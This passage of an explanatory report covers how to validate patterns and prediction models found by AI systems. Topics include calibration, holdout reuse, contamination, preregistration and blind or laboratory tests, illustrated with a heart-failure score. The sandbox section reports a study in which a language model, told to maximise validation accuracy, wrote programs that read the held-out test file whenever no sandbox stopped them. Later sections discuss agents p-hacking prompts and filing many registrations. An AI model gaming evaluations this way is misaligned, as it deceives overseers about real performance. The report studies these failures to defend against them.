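Estimating a model's calibration takes a larger sample than estimating its AUROC. For the COVID-19 model, Riley and colleagues calculated that a reasonably precise AUROC would take 347 people, while the calibration slope would take 949, including 408 who had deteriorated. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. They also simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, with 100 patients in each. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk still varied from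 about 60% to 100% between studies. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 cases. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports simulations of another model in which 100 cases gave an interval only 0.09 wide for the AUROC but 0.46 wide for the calibration slope.

### Why effects shrink

Real patterns usually look weaker in a replication because of the winner's curse. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this effect to selecting findings and estimating their effects in the same sample.

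The agent that tested 2,000 hypotheses overnight shows how large the shrinkage can be. Each of its 40 true patterns had an effect of 2.8 standard errors, enough for a power of 0.8 at the usual threshold. The Bonferroni threshold required an estimate of at least 4.2 standard errors, so a true pattern could pass only if chance inflated its estimate by at least half. The estimates for the few that passed averaged about 4.7. In new data of the same size, that average would fall 40%, to 2.8, even though the patterns had not changed.

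A team that plans a replication around the inflated estimate of 4.7 will recruit too few people. If it aimed for a power of 0.8, it would use about a third of the original sample and its true power would be 0.39, so most replications of real patterns would fail. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would still be useful.

Prediction models also perform worse on new data because they partly fit noise in the training data. Riley and colleagues note that many validation studies find calibration slopes below 1 because of this overfitting. The hospital should expect the heart-failure score to perform somewhat worse and decide in advance how much decline it would accept.

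### How reuse spoils a test set

Held-out data no longer provide an independent test of a model once results on them influence the choice of model. Suppose developers test 1,000 classifiers that guess at random on the same 100 people, half of whom have a disease. The typical classifier is right about 50% of the time, but the best is right about 66% of the time. If the developers had tested only that classifier, 66 correct guesses out of 100 would have a p-value of about 0.002. On 100 new people, it would probably be right about 50% of the time.

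A bigger test set helps if the developers chose all the classifiers in advance. If 1,000 classifiers guessed by coin flip on 10,000 people, the best would be right only about 51.6% of the time. But developers can inflate the test score much more by using each result to design the next model.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst reusing held-out data on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a low threshold in each, then combined 500 of them in a simple vote. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but the vote scored over 63% on the held-out cases.

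By luck, each chosen feature was slightly predictive in the held-out data, and the vote combined 500 of these small effects. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the features and to test the result.

### The reusable holdout

One solution is to collect a new test set after every look, which is expensive. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst use the same held-out data many times. The analyst can study the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through the algorithm:

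1. The custodian sets a tolerance, such as 0.04, and a budget for how many times the algorithm may reveal a disagreement between the two datasets.
2. The analyst submits a question whose answer is an average of values between 0 and 1, such as "What share of people does this model classify correctly?"
3. The algorithm computes the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
4. It compares the gap between the two answers with the tolerance, after adding a little random noise.
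5. If the gap is small, the algorithm returns the training answer.
6. If the gap is large, it returns the held-out answer with some noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
7. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

If a model doesn't overfit, the analyst learns little more than that the training and held-out data agree. When a model does overfit, the noise added to the answers hides the details the analyst would need to exploit the held-out data. The method comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one person. If no single person's data can change the answers much, the analyst cannot tailor a model to the particular people in the held-out data.

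Dwork and colleagues prove that, however the analyst picks the questions, every answer before the budget runs out will be within a chosen margin of the true value in the population, with a probability the custodian chooses. The required number of held-out people grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the algorithm can in principle answer enormously many. The required number of people grows much faster with the budget. When they repeated the noise experiment with Thresholdout, the algorithm prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 of the features carried a weak signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

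The proof is hard to use directly. Suppose the hospital wants 1,000 answers, all within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and sets a budget of 10. Taken literally, the theorem requires a holdout of about 70 million people. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for practical use, and their experiments used looser ones that the proof doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that the held-out people come from the same population as the people of interest, so it doesn't cover batch effects or use in another country. The basic version applies to averages such as accuracy. AUROC compares pairs of people, so it needs an extension.

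Reusing test sets has done less harm to machine-learning benchmarks than the noise experiment might suggest. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones. If reuse had caused the drop, the newer models' apparent gains should have shrunk, and they did not. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly see their results on one test set but a second one decides the winner. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

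Those results are only mildly reassuring for medicine, because a hospital may have 200 patients, whereas ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 photographs. Researchers who have never met can also reuse the same data. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) shows that false positives can accumulate when many researchers test hypotheses one after another on the same public data. Approved researchers around the world can use UK Biobank, for example, and a developer who holds out some of its participants has no record of what everyone else tried on their data.

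### When the AI system has already seen the answers

Contamination occurs when a model's pretraining data include the test data or papers about them. For example, a language model may have been trained on a paper reporting that certain proteins predict heart failure in UK Biobank. If the model builds a score from those proteins and the developers test the score on UK Biobank participants, the test partly repeats the paper's result. Even so, the system's log would show no access to the held-out file.

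If the paper had used a Swedish cohort, the model could legitimately have drawn on it to choose proteins, and UK Biobank would still be a fair test of that choice. But developers often cannot tell which papers influenced a model. Asking the model is a weak check, because it may not be able to report what shaped its choice. It is better to test on data that nobody has published or described, or that researchers collected after the model's training ended.

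When Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new arithmetic problems in 2024 to match a popular public benchmark, several families of language models did worse on the new problems, but the strongest models showed little decline. So contamination can range from trivial to serious, depending on the model.

A simpler danger is that an agent opens the test file while working. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a design that removes the file from the agent's environment. A trusted program first divides the data into an exploration set and several validation sets, one for each hypothesis. The code the agent writes then runs in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer that contains only the exploration set. The trusted program freezes the resulting model, loads the validation set outside the sandbox, and runs a statistical test that the agent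 cannot change.

To test the sandbox, Sargsyan had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 programs for each combination of dataset and prompt, and gave it the exact location of the validation file. One prompt contained ordinary instructions, while the other rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any test data it could find. Programs from the ordinary prompt never tried to read the file. Every working program from the second prompt read it without the sandbox, but none succeeded with the sandbox in place.

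The sandbox can't erase what a model learned in training. One of Sargsyan's two datasets comes with a common programming library, so a program could have rebuilt the test data without opening the file, although none did. The full system does not yet run the sandbox automatically, and an AI system could still make its model look good by comparing it with a weak one.

Testing each hypothesis on its own validation set prevents reuse, but each test gets only a fraction of the data. In one trial with five proposed improvements to a classifier, none reached significance on its own validation set. With a larger dataset of 6,000 points, the same procedure found all three real improvements and rejected two false ones. An earlier version of the procedure used cross-validation and treated the overlapping folds as independent. In a simulation with no real improvements, that version reported an improvement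 37% of the time, at a threshold that should have limited false positives to 5%.

### When an artifact replicates

The score that distinguished between two laboratories would pass a test on held-out data even if the developers had kept that data perfectly secret. Splitting a dataset at random gives both halves the same flaws, and a larger dataset only makes the misleading result more precise.

An independent cohort can also share the flaw. If two research groups each compare old frozen blood from heart-failure patients with fresher blood from healthy volunteers, any protein that breaks down in the freezer will separate patients from volunteers in both studies. Similarly, in the research on natural selection for height, the sibling data seemed to confirm the result because a bug had left the same ancestry bias in them.

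Suppose that of 100 claims that passed a first test, 20 are real, 70 are chance findings and 10 come from an artifact. A replication with a power of 0.8 passes 80% of the real claims. It requires an effect in the same direction, so it passes 2.5% of the chance findings. If the new cohort has the flaw that produced the artifact, those 10 claims pass as often as the real ones.

| Evidence after discovery | Real | Chance | Artifact |
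|---|---|---|---|
| No replication | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| One replication with the same flaw | 62% | 7% | 31% |
| Two replications with the same flaw | 67% | 0.2% | 33% |
| One replication without the flaw | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| One with the flaw and one without | 98% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Each success multiplies the odds of a real pattern against chance by 0.8 / 0.025 = 32. The odds of a real pattern against the artifact stay at 2 to 1 however many flawed cohorts confirm the result, so the probability that the pattern is real can never rise above about 67%. If the artifact is strong enough to pass every time, each success in a flawed cohort slightly lowers those odds.

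*Perspectives on scientific error* warns that too much focus on direct replication can produce "precise but wrong answers". It recommends triangulation, which *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* defines as combining methods whose biases would come from different processes. For the heart-failure score, the hospital should look for a cohort study that recruited people differently, handled their blood differently and, if possible, measured proteins with a different technology. Ideally, the suspected flaw would work in the opposite direction in that cohort, for example because the healthy people's blood spent longer in the freezer.

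Who runs the replication also matters. *Triangulation in biomedical research* notes that independent researchers succeed in replicating results less often than the original investigators do. This could be because the original investigators repeat their own mistakes or report their successes selectively, or because the independent researchers lack some practical skill. An overseer should give more weight to a success by an outside team than to one by the original team, but shouldn't treat a single outside failure as conclusive.

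### When a real pattern fails to replicate

A pattern can be real in one population and weak or absent in another. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly with polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Most of these scores come from studies of people with European ancestry.

In *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025) compared how well polygenic scores predict traits in different ancestry groups within UK Biobank. They measured accuracy as the share of variation in a trait that the score explains. Across 47 traits, the average accuracy was 54% of the European level in people of South Asian ancestry, 31% in those of East Asian ancestry and 28% in those of African ancestry.

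Much of this loss comes from genetic differences between populations, not from false discoveries. A variant in the score often has no effect of its own but lies near one that does, and the two are usually inherited together. How often they are inherited together differs between populations, as does how common each variant is. Alemu and colleagues estimate that these two differences explain 83% of the loss in accuracy for African ancestry, about a third for East Asian ancestry and a quarter for South Asian ancestry. The rest may come from differences in environment, different effects of the same variant, or biases in the original studies.

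*Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* found that accuracy falls steadily with genetic distance from the people in the training data. Even among people of European ancestry in Los Angeles, accuracy was 14% lower for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. But Wang and colleagues found that genetic distance is a poor guide to the prediction error for any one person, explaining only about 0.5% of the variation in these errors for height. For most of the 15 traits they studied, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation explained more of the variation than genetic distance did. A score could therefore fail among a hospital's own patients even if their ancestry matches the training data.

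To tell a population difference from a false discovery, an overseer can compare how many patterns replicate with how many would be expected to if all of them were real. Huang, Sallah and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of genetic loci and polygenic scores for cardiometabolic traits*, did this for genetic associations from mainly European studies, using data from about 22,000 British Pakistani and Bangladeshi people. For body mass index, 21% of the associations replicated, close to the 20% expected given the sample size and how common the variants were. Of the 184 associations that the study had a power above 0.8 to detect, nine failed to replicate.

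Associations with coronary artery disease replicated less well, at 13% against an expected 21%. Ancestry is probably not the main cause, because Huang and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they ran the same calculation in a cohort of European ancestry. Medical records may identify the disease less reliably than the original studies did, or the winner's curse may have inflated the original effect estimates and made the expected rate too high.

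The strength of the original evidence also helps distinguish false discoveries from differences between populations. *Transferability and Fine-Mapping of Genome-Wide Associated Loci for Adult Height* tested height variants in African Americans. Of the variants with strong original p-values, 70.8% transferred, compared with 38.0% of those with weaker ones. A difference between populations could affect both sets of variants, but false discoveries should be more common among the weaker associations. The comparison is imperfect because weaker associations also tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to detect.

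A failure to transfer can also reveal an artifact. Alemu and colleagues tested scores from family-based studies, which compare relatives and so remove most of the confounding by ancestry and upbringing. For body mass index, the family-based score kept 34% of its accuracy in Europeans when applied to people of African ancestry, while the ordinary score kept 5%. Part of the ordinary score's accuracy in Europeans may have come from confounding that did not exist in the other group.

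Suppose the heart-failure score has an AUROC of 0.75 in a new British cohort and 0.58 in Lagos, and both tests were large. The British result makes a chance finding unlikely, so either the populations really differ or the British cohorts share an artifact. The researchers could send stored British samples with known outcomes to the Lagos laboratory and measure the proteins again. If the score fails on those samples, it probably depends on how the British laboratories measured the proteins. If it still works, the difference more likely lies in the patients or in how staff collected their blood. Until researchers know the cause, doctors in Lagos should not use the score, even if it is sound in Britain.

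## Preregistering the claim and the test

A test on new people is fair only if nobody can adjust the claim to fit the result. If the heart-failure score does badly in a new cohort, its developers could leave out patients with kidney disease, count only severe cases as heart failure, or move the cut-off for a high score. Each change might be defensible, and one might make the score appear to work. Preregistration makes such changes visible because the claim and the test are already on public record.

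Changing only the definition of the outcome can make a model look much more accurate. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how often people would share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least 10 shares was right almost 100% of the time, but few posts get that many, so a model that always predicted "no" would also be right nearly every time. A model that predicted the number of shares from the same data explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

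### Freezing a model that nobody understands

Preregistration spread in medicine and psychology, where researchers can usually state a hypothesis in a sentence and choose the analysis before they collect data. Machine-learning developers settle most of the details while they train the model, so they have little to register at the start. *External validation of machine learning models* (Gallitto, Englert and colleagues, 2025) proposes "registered models" instead. The developers explore freely, then publicly deposit the finished model before anyone collects the data for external validation. The deposit includes every preprocessing step and all the weights (the numbers the model learned in training).

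A team with a fixed number of participants also has to decide when to stop training and freeze the model. Software from Gallitto and colleagues retrains the model as participants join, and signals when just enough places remain to validate it with a statistical power of 0.8. In simulations on four datasets, it kept up to 79% of the participants for validation when the total was small, and 8% or less when the total was large.

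Developers who want to keep their weights secret can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash that changes completely if a single weight changes. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second model with the same hash. Before the test, the hospital computes the hash of the model it received and compares it with the published one. The hospital should hold the file from the day of registration, because the hash is useless if the developers later claim to have lost the model.

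Freezing the weights is not enough. If the preprocessing code rescales each protein by the average of the cohort, the same blood sample will get different scores in different cohorts. The registration therefore has to fix the code as well, along with the threshold, population, outcome and success criterion. It should also say what will count as failure. For the heart-failure score, a short version might look like this:

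| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The score separates people who develop heart failure within ten years from people who do not |
| Model | Network file with SHA-256 hash 4e1d…a97c; the hospital holds a copy |
| Preprocessing | Code file with hash b08f…33d2, including the rule for missing proteins; no retraining or rescaling on the new data |
| Threshold | A score above 0.62 counts as high |
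| Population | People aged 50 to 79, free of heart failure, who gave blood at the hospital between 2010 and 2015 |
| Outcome | First hospital admission with heart failure as the main diagnosis, within ten years of giving blood |
| Sample | 500 cases and 500 non-cases, drawn at random; one laboratory measures the samples in random order without knowing the outcomes |
| Success | The whole 95% interval for the AUROC is above 0.70 |
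| Failure | Any other result; the developers may not repeat the test with a new threshold, population or outcome |
| Secondary analysis | The gain in AUROC over age, sex and a standard risk score, reported whatever it is |
| Prior access | Neither the developers nor the AI system has had these people's data, and the hospital has never published them |

The score will pass this test about 89% of the time if its true AUROC is 0.75, and about 3% of the time if its true AUROC is 0.70. The outcomes are already in the hospital's records, so the test is fair only if the developers cannot see them.

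Nobody needs to understand the network to do any of this. A clerk could compare the hashes, run the code and check the interval against 0.70. The overseer does need to understand who counts as a patient, what counts as heart failure and how accurate a useful score must be, but a cardiologist can answer those medical questions.

Writing a precise plan is hard. The preregistration form by Hofman and colleagues has two parts. Researchers describe the problem, data, metrics and baselines before training, then record the finished model before they open the test data. When six doctoral students in machine learning tried the form on a survey of teenage depression, several needed reminders to commit to a choice. One considered registering two ways of filling gaps in the data. Three of the six said that if the test went badly they would go back to the test data, for instance to retune the model and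 try again. Jessica Hullman concludes in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post about the same work, that registration is "still an honor system". It depends less on honesty when the hospital, rather than the developers, holds the test data.

### The record among human researchers

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before the results exist. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

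The 96% is hard to explain without bias. Even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed an average power of about 0.96, and most psychology studies have far less. But the gap between 96% and 44% doesn't measure how much bias Registered Reports remove, because researchers choose which studies to submit in that format. They may prefer it for hypotheses they doubt, such as disputed findings they want to replicate, and those would fail more often in any format.

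Preregistration without a journal's review of the plan seems to have less effect. Researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. Positive results appeared in 69% of the preregistered studies and 68% of the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. Here too, the authors chose whether to preregister, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preregistration.

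The effect may be weak partly because researchers often depart from their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined papers that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They started with 38 plans but excluded 11 because it was unclear which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details. Of the 27 studies they could check, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the authors did not fully disclose.

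Some departures from the plan are trivial. One team disclosed that it had mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of 80. But 12 of the 27 studies had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding data, and 13 had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis, either of which can easily alter a result. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* reports that four papers, 28% of its small sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every change, which is a somewhat better rate.

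Medical researchers have had to register trials for longer, but similar problems occur. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 earlier reviews covering 6,314 studies, nearly all clinical. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies changed a primary outcome between registration and publication. In one trial, researchers registered sharpness of vision after six months as the primary outcome, then published the number of people who had become short-sighted after three years. These figures include changes that the researchers disclosed, so the share of misleading reports is lower.

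A test of a frozen model is easier to keep to its plan than an analysis by a person. The hospital can register the whole test as a program, from excluding patients to calculating the AUROC, and run it without the developers. Any change to the program would change its hash. This would prevent many of the departures from preregistered plans that Claesen and colleagues found, although staff would still have to decide which records show heart failure.

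### When an AI agent files the plan

Preregistration works best when an analysis takes effort and the data are out of reach. With AI agents, neither may be true.

An agent can run thousands of analyses before it registers one. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of a number seen first to pull later estimates towards it. Varying the model, the prompt, the question and a few other details gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could run them all, choose the result they preferred and then register it as a prediction.

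Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because cost no longer limits the search. Horton and colleagues are right when the registered test just repeats an analysis that the agent has already run on the same data, because registration then adds almost nothing. But it adds a great deal when the test needs data that the agent could not have used, so Vaccaro is right in that case.

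Vaccaro's template asks for:

- the exact version of the model, with a hash if its weights are public, and its settings
- every prompt, word for word
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for handling unusable answers
- the number of prompts and models tried in pilot work, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis
- a statement that data collection has not begun

Researchers who plan to test several models must list them all in advance and report them all afterwards. They may change the design in response to early results, but only by rules they registered beforehand. Vaccaro wrote the template for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, but most of it also suits agents that make discoveries. Its weak point is the pilot history, which a dishonest researcher can invent, so the hospital would still need the software's own log of the search.

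An agent can also file thousands of plans. A developer could register tests of 1,000 worthless scores, then show the hospital only a properly dated plan that succeeded by luck. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after a delay. These defences may not stop an agent that can word 1,000 plans differently. Because the hospital controls the test data, it has a simpler defence, which is to accept only one plan from each developer. It should also ask for every plan the developer has filed elsewhere and correct for the number of plans, as it would for any other search.

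A registration is also weaker if the test outcomes were in the model's training data. Human researchers can honestly state that nobody on the team has seen the outcomes, but developers can rarely rule out that a language model was trained on them. The registration should therefore give the model's training cutoff date and list everything published about the test cohort, so that the hospital can judge whether it needs newer data.

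### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers increasingly use language models as measuring instruments, for example to sort thousands of documents into categories. This creates an opportunity for p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. A researcher can reword the prompt until the model sorts the documents in a way that supports the hypothesis. Holding back some documents offers little protection if the researcher can run the model on them at any time.

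Thomas and colleagues propose preregistering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet, so that nobody can tune a prompt to it. Researchers first settle the procedure on current models, then register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. When a company releases the first eligible model, the researchers run the registered analysis on it and treat that result as the one that counts.

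Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The answer is presumably zero, because the reviews predate widely available language models. The second was how often, in pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, the second day was lower in calories. The answer is about 50%. They ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. A result counted as manipulated if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day as lower in calories in at least 53% of the pairs.

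For the peer reviews, 23 combinations of model and configuration gave a manipulated result. In 17 of the 23 (73.9%, interval 53.5% to 87.5%), the same configuration did not give one on the next model, so the protocol would have blocked the result. For the diaries, it would have blocked 32 of 44 (72.7%, interval 58.2% to 83.7%). Thomas and colleagues also followed the protocol themselves. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had given manipulated results on the model before it, six did not give one on Grok 4.20.

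The diary results need careful interpretation, because tossing a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 manipulated results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. Across all the models, about 24% of the usable diary results reached 53%. Among configurations that had just reached it on one model, 27% did so again on the next. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on another. The protocol relies on this to remove most of the advantage of searching, but it cannot make up for a lenient threshold.

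Waiting for a newer model would not have been enough on its own. At least one configuration still gave a manipulated result on four of the six models released after the registration, so a researcher who had not committed to a configuration in advance could have found it. When Thomas and colleagues simulated a researcher who tried to beat the protocol by always registering the configuration that had worked best so far, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of manipulated results. With models from only one company it blocked at least half, though some of those estimates rest on very few cases. The protocol detected real effects about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

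The protocol suits claims that depend on measurements made with a language model. For example, the hospital might prompt a model to read doctors' notes and decide which patients developed heart failure. Someone could adjust the prompt until the protein score looked accurate, and registering the prompt for use with the next eligible model would make this much harder. The protocol does not suit the protein score itself, because the claim is about one frozen network and replacing the network would change the claim. The protocol also gives little protection against a bias that language models share, since the next model may well have it too.

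### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long argued about whether a theory earns more support from predicting a result than from accommodating it, or fitting a result already known. Patrick Maher gave an example in 1988. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the 100th. We have no reason to believe this prediction. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, including heads for the 100th, and gets the first 99 right. We should then be fairly confident that the 100th toss will be heads, even though the two lists are identical and we have no idea how the second person does it.

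Some philosophers reply that the timing of a prediction matters only as a sign of something else, such as whether anyone used the data to build the theory. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* recounts a stronger objection from Aba Szollosi and colleagues, who argue that credibility comes from how well a theory explains a phenomenon. On this view, preregistration is unnecessary for a good theory, and a test of a poor theory has little value even if it is preregistered.

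This objection is much weaker when nobody can assess the theory. A physicist can look at an equation with two adjustable numbers and see that it could not have fitted every possible result. A network with millions of adjustable numbers could have fitted almost anything, so a cardiologist learns very little from its success on known data. The overseer, like the person watching Maher's coin tosses, has to rely on a record of predictions. If the system also offers an explanation, the overseer can score that explanation by how well people predict new results when they use it.

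The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim earns support by passing a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. Registration helps outsiders judge severity because they can see what the researchers could have changed after seeing the data. Mark Rubin objects that it does this only if the researchers may not deviate from the plan. For an opaque model, that is a good argument for forbidding deviations. An expert can sometimes see that a late change to a familiar analysis is harmless, but nobody can say in advance how leaving out patients with kidney disease, for example, will affect a network that no one understands.

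Maziarz accepts that a complete preregistration makes a single result more credible, but denies that it will end the replication crisis. Journals reward novelty, and results often depend on small design choices, so research teams can register whichever design seems most likely to give a new result. He calls this "pre-hacking". For example, some older antihistamines cause a dry mouth, and patients who notice it can guess that they received the drug. A trial that compares one of these drugs with a sugar pill may therefore exaggerate its benefit. Registering the trial in full and following the plan exactly would not remove that bias.

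AI makes this objection stronger. An agent exploring a large dataset may find that the heart-failure score works mainly in people over 70 with diabetes. It could then propose a test in a clinic that mainly treats such patients, and an overseer who does not understand the score would have no reason to be suspicious. The remedy is to let the overseer choose the test. Before asking the developers for a model, the hospital should define the test population by the patients it intends to treat, and choose the outcome and the comparison. If several designs are reasonable, it can register them all, with a rule for combining the results.

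## Testing the pattern on future cases and by intervention

A registered test on existing records still requires the hospital to trust that neither the developers nor the AI system has seen the outcomes. A test on future cases doesn't, because the outcomes don't exist yet. If the developers score 10,000 healthy people today and the hospital stores the scores, the developers cannot have fitted the model to the heart failure diagnoses that doctors will make in 2036.

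Waiting for future cases also removes artifacts that diagnosis introduces into the data. In a study of existing patients, the diagnosis may have changed their drugs, their diet or the laboratory that handled their blood. Blood samples taken before diagnosis are free of these effects.

Other artifacts survive, including confounding by age and, if a clinic for high-risk patients sends all its blood to one laboratory, a batch effect. Some apparently healthy people will already have failing hearts when they give blood, so the score may be detecting existing heart failure rather than predicting it. The hospital can check this by leaving out cases diagnosed in the first two years. If doctors see the scores, they may also order more heart scans for people with high scores and so find more heart failure among them.

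Researchers can test a pattern on outcomes they don't yet know in four main ways, each stricter than the last. They can record predictions about new cases without acting on them, enter a blind challenge, test in the laboratory whether changing something has the predicted effect, or run a randomised trial in which the pattern guides some people's care. Only the trial shows directly whether using the pattern helps anyone.

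### Silent predictions

In a silent test, the model scores new patients as they arrive, but their doctors don't see the scores. In 2022, Jethro Kwong, Lauren Erdman and colleagues described a silent test of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which babies with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than guessing.

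Kwong and colleagues found that the babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they dealt with these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. These were a fairer test than the first dataset, which the team had used to make the repairs. The failure harmed nobody, since no doctor had acted on the predictions.

### Blind challenges

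In a blind challenge, many teams predict the same unpublished results and independent assessors score the predictions. The best-known is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994. Laboratories provide the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes they have measured but not published, or will soon measure. The teams submit predicted shapes before a deadline, and the assessors compare them with the measured ones.

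In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins whose structures it could not have seen. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. Nobody could follow how the network turned a protein's sequence into a shape. Biologists accepted its predictions largely because it had done so well on these unseen structures.

CASP has also shown where that trust should stop. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the 2024 round, describes predicting the fold of a single protein domain (a compact unit of a protein) as nearly solved and reports that no target's fold was missed. For groups of proteins that bind together, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets were very hard, and that each team got only about a quarter of those right. A biologist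 who knew only AlphaFold's average score could easily put too much trust in its prediction of how an antibody binds to its target.

A blind target may still be familiar, because an unpublished structure can closely resemble a published one. In *RNA Puzzles*, a talk on a similar challenge for RNA molecules, Zhichao Miao (2026) calls data leakage "a real AI-era risk" and separates predictions based on known templates from those made from scratch. If 100 teams enter and there are few targets, the winner may also be lucky rather than the best, so an overseer should look for success over several rounds.

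Hospitals could run a similar challenge for heart-failure scores. A laboratory can measure a protein's shape within months, but hospitals would have to wait much longer for the answers.

### Laboratory experiments

Some patterns make predictions that a laboratory can test in weeks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind five target proteins. The company Onava then made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets.

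The rate varied a lot by target. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successes for one target, then 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a rate of 19%. The two programs' rates are only roughly comparable unless both are tested on the same targets with the same laboratory test.

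A success rate of 11% can be very useful to a protein designer, although it would be terrible for a test that decided who needed heart surgery. The laboratory identifies the 35 designs that work, and when a design fails, the only loss is the money spent testing it. The overseer doesn't need to trust the model, provided that every design is tested in the laboratory before anyone relies on it. A design that binds its target may still fail as a drug, because a drug must also bind little else, remain stable, have the intended effect and be safe.

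Computer benchmarks are a poor substitute for such tests. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier protein model, says that these evaluations often have limited value because better scores may not make a model more useful in the real world.

The 35 successes are weaker evidence about GPT-6.2's reasoning than about the proteins. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and chose which candidates to test, so they may account for much of the success. To check this, researchers could give the same models shapes from a simpler program and have the laboratory test both sets without knowing which was which. For one target, GPT-6.2 began by proposing how the two proteins might interact. A protein can bind in a different way from the one proposed, so to test the proposal, researchers would have to measure the structure of the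 bound pair or alter the proposed points of contact.

In October 2025, researchers at Google and Yale University described an experiment with C2S-Scale, a language model trained on the gene activity of single cells. They used it to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, looking for one that would make tumour cells display more of the molecular fragments that immune cells recognise, but only when a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug, would do this.

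The team tested the prediction on a type of human cell that was not in the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect and a low dose of interferon had a modest one, but together they increased the display of fragments by about 50%. The test was demanding because the prediction would have been wrong if the drug had worked without interferon or had failed to work with it.

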